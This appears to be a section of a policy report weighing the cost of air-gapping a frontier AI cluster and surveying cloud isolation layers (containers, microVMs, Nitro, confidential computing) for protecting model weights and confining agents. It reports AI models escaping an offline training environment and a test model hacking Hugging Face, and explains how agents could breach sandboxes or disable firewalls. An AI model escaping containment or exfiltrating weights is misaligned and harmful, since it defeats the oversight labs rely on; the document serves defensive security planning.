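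## What physical isolation costs

A lab that knows how much an air gap slows its work can estimate what the delay costs, because AI chips lose value even when idle. The lab would also have to pay for a secure building, vetted staff, copies of outside services and parts that it can't return to the manufacturer. The estimates below combine published prices for ordinary data centres with assumptions about isolation, so they are better for comparing costs than for predicting the total.

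### A $10 billion cluster

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on a cluster of 100,000 AI chips that draws 200 megawatts. The property firm JLL forecasts that ordinary data centre construction will average $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter article *What If the AI Boom Doesn't Need More Data Centers?* At that price, the building would cost about $2.3 billion. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* (2026) puts the chips that Meta is installing in Ohio at about $60,000 each, so 100,000 would cost $6 billion. The remaining $1.7 billion would pay for networking, storage and other equipment.

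If the lab writes the cluster off over five years, it loses:

$10 billion / 5 = $2 billion a year

Each 1% of usable time lost therefore costs $20 million, and a month with every chip idle costs about $167 million. Electricity would add about $200 million a year at the price The Next Platform assumed for El Capitan, but the lab would pay most of that with or without an air gap.

A connected cluster can also lose time to security problems. OpenAI paused frontier training after a model got out of its offline environment on 20 September, and resumed reinforcement learning and inference on 1 October, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat. Leaving every chip idle for eleven days would cost the example lab about $60 million. OpenAI's loss per chip was probably smaller, because it used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments during the pause.

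### The extra costs, item by item

The next table estimates what isolating the whole research network would add each year, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Low | Base | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure construction, shielding and offices | 55 | 133 | 266 |
| Duplicated services | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Vetted staff | 20 | 60 | 300 |
| Destroyed parts | 45 | 90 | 720 |
| Chips idle while repairs wait | 10 | 20 | 180 |
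| Slower research | 40 | 200 | 800 |
| Capacity that customers can't use | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 190 | 643 | 2,866 |

The construction figure covers the continuous walls, double doors, radio shielding and separate power equipment in the draft SL5 Standard. The base case assumes that these add 25%, or $565 million, to the cost of the building. Shielded racks could account for $156 million of that, assuming $50,000 per rack and 3,125 racks with four eight-chip servers each. Secure offices for 1,000 researchers, at $100,000 per desk, add another $100 million. The low and high cases assume building premiums of 10% and 50%, and desks at $50,000 and $200,000.

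Among the duplicated services, copies of websites and software repositories need little hardware, but a separate machine for testing updates costs much more. If that machine were a tenth the size of the main cluster, the same proportion as Livermore's Tuolumne, it would cost the example lab $1 billion. The base case assumes it costs 2% as much as the main cluster, and the low case assumes 1%.

OpenAI has already paid for part of this, because it could reuse its offline world of stored pages and simulations behind an air gap. InfoCom notes that nobody yet knows whether these will work as well for training as the open web. If they don't, training will be less effective at any lab that does it offline, even if the lab's cluster remains physically connected.

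The base case assumes 200 extra staff at $300,000 each, or $60 million in total. They include technicians, guards, escorts, network engineers and the people who screen incoming data. The Common Sense Institute, a think tank, puts average pay in the data centre industry at about $126,000, according to KSCJ 1360's *CSI report finds Iowa is Midwest leader in data center development* (2026). At that rate, 200 people would earn about $25 million. The other $35 million would have to cover benefits, recruitment, vetting, equipment and extra pay for accepting the restrictions. This allowance seems generous for technicians, though perhaps not for security engineers.

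The low case has 100 staff at $200,000 each, and the high case has 500 at $400,000 each. The high case also includes an extra $100,000 a year for each of the 1,000 researchers, to compensate them for the monitoring, the limits on later jobs and the windowless offices.

Money can't solve every staffing problem. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals and warns that the Chinese government could pressure them. A lab that couldn't clear some of its best researchers would lose their work on protected models, and this loss would appear in the table as slower research.

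Destroyed parts can cost more than the people who replace them. At Vela's average failure rate, 12,500 servers need about 3,000 repairs a year. GPUs and their memory caused about half of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, so the base case assumes that half of the repairs end with the lab destroying one chip:

3,000 × 0.5 × $60,000 = $90 million a year

An ordinary cluster needs replacement chips too, but its supplier might repair the old ones or replace them under warranty. The calculation assumes that the isolated lab gets neither benefit. The low case halves the number of destroyed chips, while the high case assumes that the lab destroys the whole eight-chip board whenever a chip fails. A lab could avoid most of that expense by removing and destroying only the permanent memory, or by setting up a repair shop inside the Red Zone.

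None of the cases includes a premium for parts from more trusted suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that existing components could carry Chinese sabotage into a secure data centre and says the remedies come with "hard trade-offs". Most of the world's AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan, so a lab has few other places to buy from.

The cost of idle chips depends on how long each repair takes. If a repair takes two weeks, about 1% of servers are out of service at Vela's average failure rate and about 9% at Titan's. These are the base and high cases, and the low case is an assumed 0.5%.

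Slower research costs money because the lab needs the cluster for longer to get the same result. The base case assumes that projects take 10% longer, as they would if a tenth of the work took twice as long. The low case of 2% would require excellent internal copies and a strong internal model. The high case of 40% corresponds to a fifth of the work taking three times as long.

This method may overstate the loss of chip time, because a training run doesn't stop while a researcher waits for a software package. A lab with a long queue of useful experiments could keep its chips busy. But it would still have to pay the researchers while they waited, which the table leaves out. If 1,000 researchers each cost the lab $1 million a year, a 10% delay would waste $100 million of their time annually.

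The last item is the cost of losing the flexibility to move chips from research to serving customers when demand rises, which a lab can do on an ordinary cluster. The base case assumes that the lab would have used 5% of its chip time to serve customers and now has only low-value work for those chips. The lost revenue would be larger than the $100 million in the table, because customers' payments also cover electricity, support and profit.

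The loss could equally be zero, because if Thiergart and colleagues are right about the value of internal research, a lab close to automating that research would have no reason to lend its chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

In the base case, physical isolation costs about a third of the cluster's yearly write-off. In the low case it costs under a tenth, and in the high case it costs more than the cluster itself. The high case is unlikely as a whole because it uses the worst assumption for every item.

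If a lab moved from the base case to the high case on one item at a time, destroying whole boards would add $630 million a year and slower research would add $600 million. No other item would add more than $300 million. The lab can avoid most of the cost of destroying boards by choosing a better disposal method. It has less control over research speed, so slower research is probably the largest cost. Once projects take 22% longer, the delay costs more than everything else in the base case combined.

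Cutting the delay from 10% to 5% would save a lab $100 million a year, enough to employ 333 more people at $300,000 each. Hiring extra reviewers to clear software packages within an hour could easily pay for itself. A second shift of escorts could too, if researchers often had to wait for an escort.

If the cluster were written off over only three years, it would lose $3.3 billion in value a year, and the base-case cost of delay would rise to about $970 million. Three years may be more realistic for a frontier lab, because newer chips can make old ones uneconomic before they wear out.

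Extra staff add proportionally more to the cost of a smaller cluster, because even a small site needs someone on duty at night, guards on the doors and people to check deliveries. At a $1 billion cluster, 100 extra staff would cost the equivalent of 15% of the yearly write-off, compared with 3% in the example.

### Three options

A lab could isolate its whole research network, isolate only the systems that hold weights, or build a small separate cluster for dangerous tests. The next table shows the cost of each option in millions of dollars a year. The figures for the first option come from the base case, and those for the other two are calculated in the same way.

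| Item | Whole research network | Only systems with weights | Small test cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional computing hardware | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Secure construction, shielding and offices | 133 | 113 | 5 |
| Duplicated services | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Vetted staff | 60 | 45 | 12 |
| Destroyed parts | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Chips idle while repairs wait | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Slower research | 200 | 100 | 0 |
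| Capacity that customers can't use | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 643 | 488 | 48 |

Isolating only the weights would still require the secure building, inspected parts and escorts for almost the whole cluster, because a chip can't train or run a model without at least part of the model's weights in memory. The savings come mainly from researchers, who could stay at ordinary desks and use the internet for most of their work. The table assumes that this halves the delay.

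The price falls much further if the lab protects only its most valuable model. If only 30% of the chips ever held protected weights, the total would fall from $488 million to about $260 million. But the lab would have to choose those chips before building the enclave, and could not easily expand it for a larger run.

This option leaves both the lab's research methods and its agents' execution servers on a connected network.

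The small test cluster is cheapest because testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. The estimate assumes 1,000 chips at the same all-in price per chip as the main cluster, for a total of $100 million, or $20 million a year. By nacicankaya's estimate for DeepSeek's models, 1,000 chips could produce about 1.5 million tokens per second, enough for 30,000 agents each using 50 tokens per second. A larger model would support fewer agents, but a test rarely needs that many. The table also assumes that secure construction doubles the price of a two-megawatt building, that 40 extra staff run the site, and that the lab spends $50 million over five years on machines for the agents to attack and on offline copies of outside services.

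Several security specialists recommended something like this after the Hugging Face break-in. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew that such a test should be run in an environment completely air-gapped from the internet. Experts interviewed for Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking skills.

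An isolated test cluster would have addressed the July break-in, which began in a test, but not the escape on 20 September, which happened in OpenAI's training environment. Models learn to act as agents during reinforcement learning, which needs far more chips than the test cluster has. That training would therefore stay on the main cluster, where dangerous behaviour can first appear. The weights on the main cluster would be as easy to steal as before. The test cluster would hold another copy that needs protection, and staff would have to deliver every new version of the model to it.

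Isolated tests may also be less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some specialists are considering connecting their test sandboxes to the internet, contrary to the industry's long-standing practice, to learn what models can do in the real world. A lab could build copies of real systems behind the air gap, but its results would depend on how accurate the copies were.

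The table leaves out the cost of release delays, which could change the comparison. If the lab left its main cluster idle for a week while waiting for test results, it would lose about $38 million, almost as much as the test cluster costs in a year. In practice the lab would start other work on the main cluster, but it would also feel pressure to shorten the tests.

### New buildings and retrofits

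A lab building a new site can design the shielding and sealed ducts from the start, but it has to wait for construction. According to Cleanview, the first five buildings at Meta's data centre in New Albany, Ohio, each took two to three years. Meta then roughly halved the time by putting chips in tents of about 125,000 square feet. It would be hard to make a tent meet rules that call for soundproof walls forming one continuous barrier, so a lab that wanted a Red Zone would probably have to give up this shortcut while its competitors used it.

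Ordinary data center projects are already running late. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that two buildings at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, were still not online in June 2026. The developer had started them in March 2025 and planned to finish in a year. During the site's first winter of operation, problems with power and cooling equipment took it offline for days at a time.

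The Week's *Data centers* blames delays across the industry on shortages of workers and gas turbines, limits of the electricity grid, slow permits and local opposition. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may come into use in the near term. Banyan Hill counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Secure construction would add work to projects that already face these problems.

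A lab also has to time its chip purchases well. In the example, $6 billion of chips would lose $100 million in value for every month they sat in a warehouse before the shielding passed inspection.

Retrofitting avoids the search for land and electricity, but the lab has to shut at least part of the site during the work. Suppose the example cluster fills four halls and each takes three months to convert. Closing the halls one at a time would waste as much chip time as shutting the whole cluster for three months, worth about $500 million. Construction would probably cost more than the $565 million premium for a new building, because workers would have to tear out pipes, cables and ducts before they could seal the walls. A retrofit might therefore cost over $1 billion. It could still be the better choice for a lab that needed protection within a year, if the building was suitable.

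A lab that rents its computing may not be free to isolate it physically. OpenAI did not own any data centres outright and bought capacity from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according to CNBC sources cited by Futurism. A tenant would need its landlord's agreement to rebuild the walls, vet the maintenance staff and keep other customers' equipment out of the Red Zone. It could negotiate these terms more easily before signing a lease on a new site.

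A retrofit also can't add security features to chips that lack them, so a lab that installed such chips would have to replace them or accept weaker protection.

### Lead times for the whole programme

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary building at Meta's Ohio site | Two to three years |
| New protections in AI chips | "Years", according to the draft SL5 Standard |
| Government effort to raise weight protection from level 3 to level 5 | About 12 months, in Dean's estimate |
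| Switching a prepared lab to level 5 | Six months at most, the SL5 Task Force's target |

In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force wanted US labs to be able to deploy level 5 within three years, ideally sooner. The draft standard that followed in March 2026 aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029. A lab that broke ground in November 2026 and built at Meta's ordinary pace would finish between late 2028 and late 2029, so it has little time left even if security requires no extra construction work. By June, the two Abilene buildings had already taken at least 25% longer than scheduled. A similar overrun would move the lab's finish to between spring 2029 and summer 2030.

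Most of the cost of isolation would begin only when the lab disconnected. These later costs are $410 million a year in the base case, from slower research, destroyed parts, idle chips and lost flexibility. The other $233 million a year is for construction, offices, duplicated services and vetted staff, and most of it would begin before the lab disconnected. A lab that prepared but never disconnected would therefore spend up to $233 million a year for the option to disconnect.

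The lab could still lose the benefit of preparing if it did not maintain its arrangements. Cleared staff leave, internal copies go out of date, and researchers who have never worked offline will find on the first day that tools are missing. An occasional week of disconnected work would help find these problems. At the base delay of 10%, a week would cost about $4 million in cluster time.

### Competition and the price of acting alone

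In October 2026, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He called this a huge overhead and said he wasn't sure the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone, according to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026).

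Adler's point about Iowa depends on the type of air gap. If the lab allows no connection between sites, he is right, and the lab would have to persuade hundreds of highly paid people to move or travel. Some would join a competitor. The encrypted links in the draft SL5 Standard would let them stay where they are, so some of Adler's overhead results from a stricter air gap than the draft requires.

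Scott reports in *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face* that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, supports air-gapped networks but doesn't expect companies to pay for them until someone forces them to. Her prediction is compatible with Adler's doubts, because a company that gains too little from isolation to justify the cost will put it off, even if isolation would be worth the money to society as a whole.

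Suppose a theft or escape would cost the company $10 billion. Isolation at $643 million a year would pay for itself only if it lowered the yearly chance of such an event by more than 6.4 percentage points. The company has no statistics on how often these events happen, so executives can easily persuade themselves that the chance was already low. Other people also bear much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with the July break-in, and a stolen model could be used against people who had never been the lab's customers.

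There is evidence that OpenAI has already put release dates ahead of security. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of model tests months before the July incident. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the company added no new security measures. The employees are unnamed, but the reporters saw some of the messages. If the company would not slow its tests for better monitoring, it probably would not have adopted an air gap voluntarily.

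The labs have since accepted some delay without a law requiring it. OpenAI stopped frontier training in September and moved it offline. Anthropic had started limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to The Vanguard USA. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of Biderman's view, because both companies acted after embarrassing public failures and chose measures much cheaper than an air gap.

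Competition could also make isolation cost much more than the base case. If a lab's projects take 10% longer and an equally good rival's don't, the lab will be about five weeks behind after a year. If they take 40% longer, it will be nearly three and a half months behind. Customers can switch models quickly, so even a few weeks could matter. A hypothetical company with $30 billion in yearly sales that lost 5% of them would lose $1.5 billion, more than twice the base cost of isolation.

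If every leading lab had to isolate its research at the same time, each would still be delayed and have to pay for the walls and staff, but this competitive loss would largely disappear. Adler's doubt was specifically about a company that went first. The rule would have to cover foreign labs to remove the loss completely, and it would favour companies that could spread the fixed costs over a larger cluster.

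Governments could also share the expense by helping with vetting or construction, which would reduce the smaller costs in the base case. This would help less with slower research, unless the government also required the lab's competitors to accept the same delay.

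## How cloud providers isolate customers by virtualisation

A lab that does not build a physically isolated site usually runs its work on connected machines, often rented ones. Cloud providers rent space in the same data centres to competing companies and to customers they have barely vetted, so they have to assume that any customer might attack the others. They keep customers apart mainly by virtualisation, in which software and specialised hardware make one physical computer behave like several. Labs use the same techniques on their own servers to confine the code that AI agents run.

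### From containers to whole machines

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware. To open a file or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in how it handles any one of them could let a program do something forbidden. The layers of isolation differ mainly in which kernel receives these calls.

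Containers are light and convenient, but every container on a machine sends its calls to the same host kernel. The kernel gives each container its own view of files, processes and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time it can use. Filters can block some calls entirely. However, the developers of gVisor, an open-source sandboxing tool, point out that the same kernel enforces those filters, so a flaw in one permitted call could give a program control of the host. A customer must therefore trust the whole kernel, and the risk grows with the number of strangers using it. Alex Zenla, founder of the security company Edera, told LinuxInsider that when thousands of sessions share a kernel, every tenant becomes another attacker against it. Edera sells a competing product, but Zenla's reasoning is sound because one successful attack exposes every other container on the machine.

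gVisor puts a substitute kernel, called the Sentry, between the container and the host. The Sentry is an ordinary program that carries out system calls itself, including those for managing memory and running several tasks at once. gVisor never passes a container's call straight to the host kernel, though the Sentry makes some host calls of its own, from a restricted set. An attacker would normally have to break the Sentry first and then find a second flaw in the small part of the host kernel that it can reach. There may also be an easier way out. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a program doesn't need to break out of its sandbox if it can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

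A microVM gives each workload its own kernel, and the processor keeps the microVMs' memory separate. A program that takes over this kernel still controls only its own microVM. To reach the host, it would have to escape through the virtual machine monitor, the host program that supplies the microVM's disk and network connection. *SideKernel* (2026), a design for confining coding agents on Apple computers, relies on this argument. It lists AWS and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the users of the monitor Firecracker.

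AWS wrote Firecracker in the programming language Rust and kept it small by leaving out almost every device in a normal computer. According to AWS, the launch version offered a network device, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting the machine. Kata Containers, another project, runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines, so developers can keep their existing container packages. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the host still handles some system calls.

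A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary but more virtual hardware. It can run almost any operating system, use a GPU and stay in service for months. The customer has to trust the hypervisor and any other host software that handles devices. In a traditional design, that other software is a privileged operating system. Microsoft's *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet* describes a host system that has direct access to the physical storage controllers and network adapters and gives each customer virtual versions of them. A flaw in this system could do as much damage as a flaw in the hypervisor.

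Virtual machines on the same server can also leak information without an ordinary software flaw. One customer may infer another's secrets by timing operations on shared parts of the processor, which is called a side channel. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains how its main cloud service, EC2, limits this. A typical virtual machine with 16 virtual processors has exclusive use of eight physical cores and 32 gibibytes of memory for as long as it runs, so the small caches built into each core stay private. Virtual machines of some sizes share the larger third-level cache with other customers, but a customer can avoid this by renting one big enough to fill a whole processor. On the cheaper "burstable" machines, customers take turns on the same cores, and the hypervisor clears the leftover state at each switch.

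For stronger isolation, a customer can rent a whole server. On AWS's Dedicated Hosts, the provider's hypervisor still runs, but all the virtual machines belong to one customer. Microsoft's *Virtual machine isolation in Azure* describes virtual machine sizes that each occupy a whole server. Microsoft withdraws these sizes when it retires the hardware they run on, so customers have to move to another size from time to time.

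Bare metal servers also remove the provider's hypervisor, so the customer's operating system runs directly on the processor. The customer can then install its own hypervisor, as VMware does on AWS, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020). A lab could run thousands of microVMs this way, and they would share processors only with the lab's other work. However, a customer with direct control of the hardware might tamper with its firmware, and the changes could remain when the next customer uses the server.

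| Layer | What it separates | What remains shared | What the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A program's view of files, processes and network | Host kernel and hardware | The whole host kernel |
| Container with gVisor | The above, plus most system calls | Part of the host kernel, and hardware | The Sentry and part of the host kernel |
| MicroVM | A small system with its own kernel | Host software and hardware | Processor, monitor and host kernel |
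| Full virtual machine | A complete operating system | Hardware and the provider's host software | Processor, hypervisor and device software |
| Dedicated host | One customer's virtual machines from all others | Network, storage and management systems | The same software as for a full virtual machine |
| Bare metal | One customer's whole server | Network, storage and management systems | Firmware and the provider's control hardware |

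Researchers regularly find flaws in all of these layers, so providers combine several of them and update them often.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Under the older Xen hypervisor, AWS ran networking, storage and management software on the same processors as its customers' virtual machines, according to ServeTheHome. In 2017, AWS launched the Nitro System, which moved these jobs to separate cards inside each server.

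Each card is a small computer with its own processor and firmware. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes several types. Network cards connect virtual machines to their owners' networks. Storage cards handle local drives and remote disks. Both encrypt the data that passes through them. The encryption keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, so code that took over the server's main processors could not read the keys. Another card, the Nitro Controller, manages the whole server.

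A server starts up and takes on a customer roughly as follows:

1. The Controller checks its own firmware. If it finds an unapproved change, the boot process stops and AWS takes the server out of service.
2. A separate Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset while the Controller checks the rest of the server's firmware.
3. The Controller lets the processors start and loads the hypervisor onto them from a read-only virtual drive.
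4. When a customer orders a virtual machine, AWS's management systems send the Controller an authenticated command. The Controller tells the hypervisor which cores, memory and devices to assign.
5. The cards connect the new virtual machine to its network and disks. From then on, its data moves directly to and from the cards without passing through the hypervisor.

The remaining hypervisor only starts and stops virtual machines, divides up the processor and memory, assigns devices such as GPUs, and recovers from some hardware errors. It has no networking code, general file system, device drivers or command line. An attacker who took it over would therefore have few tools, and could reach the network only through the cards.

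The Security Chip also protects against threats from bare metal customers. It sits between the main processors and the memory chips that hold firmware, and stops the processors from changing the chips' contents.

AWS's *Passive communications design* describes a further precaution. The hypervisor only responds to commands from the Controller, and the Controller only responds to commands from AWS's management network. Neither initiates communication, and even routine usage figures stay on the Controller until the management network collects them. If either component tries to contact something else, the cause must be a bug or a compromise, so AWS can treat the attempt as an alarm. Unlike a data diode, this design relies on firmware to enforce the rule, because the physical connection carries data both ways.

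AWS employees can't log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory, according to AWS. Staff maintaining a server can use only a limited set of commands, which the system authenticates and records and which don't reveal customer data. AWSInsider (April 2024) reported that AWS had extended this claim to servers with AI chips, including data that customers send to a GPU.

The restriction makes some faults harder to fix. When AWS's engineers can't diagnose a subtle problem from outside, they have to reproduce it with the customer's help on separate debugging hardware. The draft SL5 Standard's ban on interactive coding near the weights would cause a similar inconvenience. AWS has the advantage of a huge number of similar servers, so it can take a faulty one out of use and investigate it without rushing.

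*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims. An architecture review is good evidence that the design could work as AWS claims, but weaker evidence that every server in AWS's data centres matches the design.

In 2026, AWS added a mathematical proof for part of the hypervisor. InfoQ (2026) covered the release in June, along with new servers based on AWS's Graviton5 processor. The component is called the Nitro Isolation Engine, and the rest of the hypervisor has to go through it to reach a customer's memory, processor state or devices. Testing can check only some of the situations that a program might meet, whereas a proof covers every situation in its mathematical model. Wilson puts the proof at 330,000 lines, which a computer has checked. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation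 Engine*, lists what it establishes:

- One virtual machine's private data stays secret from unauthorised parties, and they can't alter it.
- Each verified request to the component does exactly what its specification requires.
- The code never stops with a runtime error.
- The code never reads or writes memory outside the areas it should use.

Saidi's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is broader than what AWS has proved so far. The proof covers requests to create, run and remove a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly. It probably gives little assurance about side channels, which arise from the behaviour of the hardware. It applies only to Graviton5 servers, so a lab whose GPUs are attached to a different main processor doesn't benefit yet. AWS plans to extend the proofs and let third parties inspect them along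 with the source code.

### Microsoft's and Google's versions

Microsoft's equivalent, Azure Boost, became generally available in November 2023. It moves networking, storage and some management from the main processors to dedicated hardware. *GA* (2023), the launch announcement, describes it as "adding another layer of logical isolation". "Logical" is accurate because the server remains connected.

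Azure Boost checks a server much as Nitro does. A security chip called Cerberus verifies the server's firmware, and the server must then prove its condition to an outside service, a process called attestation. Microsoft keeps customers off any server that fails and restores it offline. The Boost hardware runs only code that Microsoft has signed, and gives each of its own programs only the permissions it needs. These features are available on selected sizes of virtual machine, so a customer must check which protections come with the machines it rents.

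Google calls its version Titanium. Its cards take over networking and storage, and its Titan chips verify the software that a server starts with. Google Cloud's *Titanium* lists the virtual machine types that use it. These virtual machines run on KVM, an open-source hypervisor built into Linux. Honig and Porter (2017) described how Google hardened KVM and searched it for weaknesses.

Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) is unusually explicit about the attackers Google defends against, listing rogue insiders with physical access alongside insiders with login credentials and outside attackers. Technicians have a legitimate reason to open servers, so Google plans for one who steals a drive, removes a memory module or taps a cable. It treats every wire and connector outside a chip's package as untrusted, and encrypts data accordingly. Metal detectors in its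 data centres can find a smuggled drive, but the encryption should protect the data even if one gets out.

Encryption addresses the same problem as the escorts and two-person teams in the draft SL5 Standard. It suits a site with thousands of servers better, because it protects a drive whether or not anyone is watching the technician. But a processor has to decrypt data to compute with it, so a site that relies on encryption instead of supervision also needs chips that protect the data during computation.

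The companies also describe different protections against their own administrators. AWS says it has removed every way for its operators to log in to a customer's server. Google requires several people to approve administrative actions, and offers confidential computing as a technical barrier against its staff. Neither company's protections automatically cover all its products, so a lab choosing between them would have to compare specific machine types.

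### Keeping networks apart

Virtual private networks let many customers share the same cables and switches while each appears to have its own network. On AWS, the network card applies the customer's firewall rules, limits the traffic's speed and chooses its route, according to martoc's notes from an AWS talk (*Nitro*, 2019). The card also wraps each packet in an outer packet that identifies the customer's network. The card at the other end removes the wrapper and delivers the contents only to a machine on that network, so two customers can use the same internal addresses without receiving each other's data. AWS's newer cards also encrypt the traffic between virtual machines.

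An agent that gains administrator rights in a virtual machine can switch off a firewall running inside it. If the firewall runs on a separate card, the agent would have to attack the card or the systems that give the card its rules, even after breaking through the hypervisor. This makes the card a good place to block outgoing traffic from an execution server. A lab could also use the card's speed limit to slow the theft of weights, but management commands can change that limit, unlike the hardware cap in the draft SL5 Standard.

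Training clusters have a second, much faster network. Within a server or rack, Nvidia's GPUs exchange data over links called NVLink. Between servers, they often use InfiniBand, a network built for supercomputers. To save time, one machine can write directly into another's memory, bypassing the operating system at both ends. Ordinary firewalls don't inspect this traffic. Zenla warns that products advertised as bypassing the processor and operating system also bypass firewalls, network policies and monitoring.

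Providers divide these networks into partitions instead. On InfiniBand, a management program gives each group of machines a partition key, and the network hardware discards packets with the wrong key. On NVLink, management software can enable links only among GPUs that belong to the same customer. Anyone who controls the management software can change the partitions, so providers have to prevent customers from accessing it. A partition also doesn't separate the machines inside it. It would stop an agent that took over one server in a training job from reaching another customer's job, but not from attacking the other servers in its own.

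### Why GPUs are harder to share

A hypervisor can closely control how a virtual machine uses a processor. It has much less control over a GPU. Customers need nearly all of a GPU's speed, so providers usually attach it directly to one virtual machine, an arrangement called passthrough. The customer's software then sends commands straight to the chip, and the hypervisor doesn't inspect them. A hardware unit in the server limits which parts of the main memory the GPU can read or change. If someone configures that unit badly, a customer could use the GPU to reach the memory of other virtual machines.

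The driver, the software that operates the GPU, is another weak point. Zenla notes that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs with the highest privilege, and that a bug in one can give an attacker access to all the host kernel's memory. Containers are the most exposed because all the containers on a server share one driver in one kernel. With passthrough, each customer's virtual machine has its own copy of the driver, so a driver bug should endanger only that customer. The GPU's firmware remains a concern because it stays on the chip when the customer leaves.

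Splitting one GPU between several customers is harder still. Some Nvidia data centre GPUs can divide their memory and computing units into up to seven hardware partitions. Software can also let several programs take turns on the same GPU, usually with weaker separation. Hypervisors, by contrast, have been used and attacked in public clouds for many years. Zenla, a vendor, estimates that GPU security is a decade behind CPU virtualisation. The gap is hard to measure in years, but Firecracker launched without GPU support, which is consistent with GPU security lagging behind. Leaving out accelerators and passthrough helped AWS keep the program small enough to secure.

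For frontier training, a lab can avoid most of this by renting whole servers, since a training job needs every GPU in them anyway. The remaining danger comes from the previous tenant, so the provider has to clear the GPU's memory and check its firmware between customers. Google's list of threats includes a bare metal customer who looks for a vulnerable component that would let them stay on the machine and attack later tenants.

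Agents' execution servers usually need no GPU, so microVMs suit them well. The exception is an agent doing AI research, which may need to train a small model as part of a task. A lab could give that agent a virtual machine with a whole GPU and leave much of the chip idle, or let several agents share a GPU and accept weaker isolation.

### Confidential computing on current chips

Ordinary virtualisation protects customers from each other but requires them to trust the provider's hypervisor. Confidential computing tries to remove that requirement. With a model's weights, it works roughly like this:

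1. The main processor creates a virtual machine whose memory it encrypts with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have.
2. The processor and the GPU each produce a signed report of their identity and the software they are running.
3. The lab checks the reports, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights.
4. The weights travel to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts them inside its own package and refuses requests from the host to read its memory.

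Google Cloud claims that even a malicious hypervisor can't read a virtual machine protected in this way. Google Cloud combines Intel's version of this protection for main processors with Nvidia's version for GPUs to run part of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for Apple's devices.

The gaps that Thiergart and colleagues found in current chips limit this protection. Nvidia's GPUs depend on the main processor's secure area, so a flaw in that area would also endanger the weights on the GPU. The chip suppliers' promises don't cover physical attacks, and Google's own precautions against rogue technicians can't extend those promises. A lab that fears a bribed technician therefore still needs guards, escorts or tamper-resistant enclosures for servers that use confidential computing.

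Encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU takes some time. A job that loads the weights once and then sends short text messages should lose little speed, while one that constantly moves large amounts of data could lose much more. Training across many servers also requires encrypting the links between GPUs, which are the busiest part of the system.

AWS's Nitro Enclaves instead creates a second virtual machine, called an enclave, from some of the cores and memory of the customer's existing one. The enclave has no permanent storage or remote login. A lab could use one to hold decryption keys that its own administrators can't read. Because the Nitro hypervisor enforces the separation, the customer has to trust AWS's design, while Intel's version is meant to work even if an attacker controls the hypervisor. Wilson, a vice president at Amazon, acknowledges that confidential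 computing fundamentally requires trust.

Confidential computing also does nothing to contain an agent, because it stops outsiders from looking into a virtual machine but doesn't stop the programs inside from sending data out. It could make an escape harder to notice, because the provider's security staff can no longer examine the virtual machine's memory. A lab that ran agents this way would have to put its own monitoring inside the virtual machine or watch the network traffic.

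### Start-up times and lost performance

More strongly isolated environments usually take longer to start. According to an AWS whitepaper dated February 2024, a Firecracker microVM can start in as little as 125 milliseconds, with a memory overhead of as little as 5 mebibytes. AWS says a bare metal server can take 20 minutes or more to become available because it has to check all its hardware and firmware.

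At the other extreme, *Sandlock* (May 2026) proposes a sandbox that uses the existing Linux kernel's security features and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. It avoids setting up a container or microVM, which can be excessive when an agent only needs to run a 50-millisecond Python program, but it leaves the host kernel shared.

How much the start-up time matters depends on the length of the job:

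start-up share = start-up time / (start-up time + job time)

| Length of job | Sandlock's target (10 ms) | Firecracker (125 ms) | Bare metal (20 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | 17% | 71% | Almost 100% |
| 10 seconds | 0.1% | 1.2% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | Under 0.01% | 0.02% | 67% |
| 24 hours | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 1.4% |

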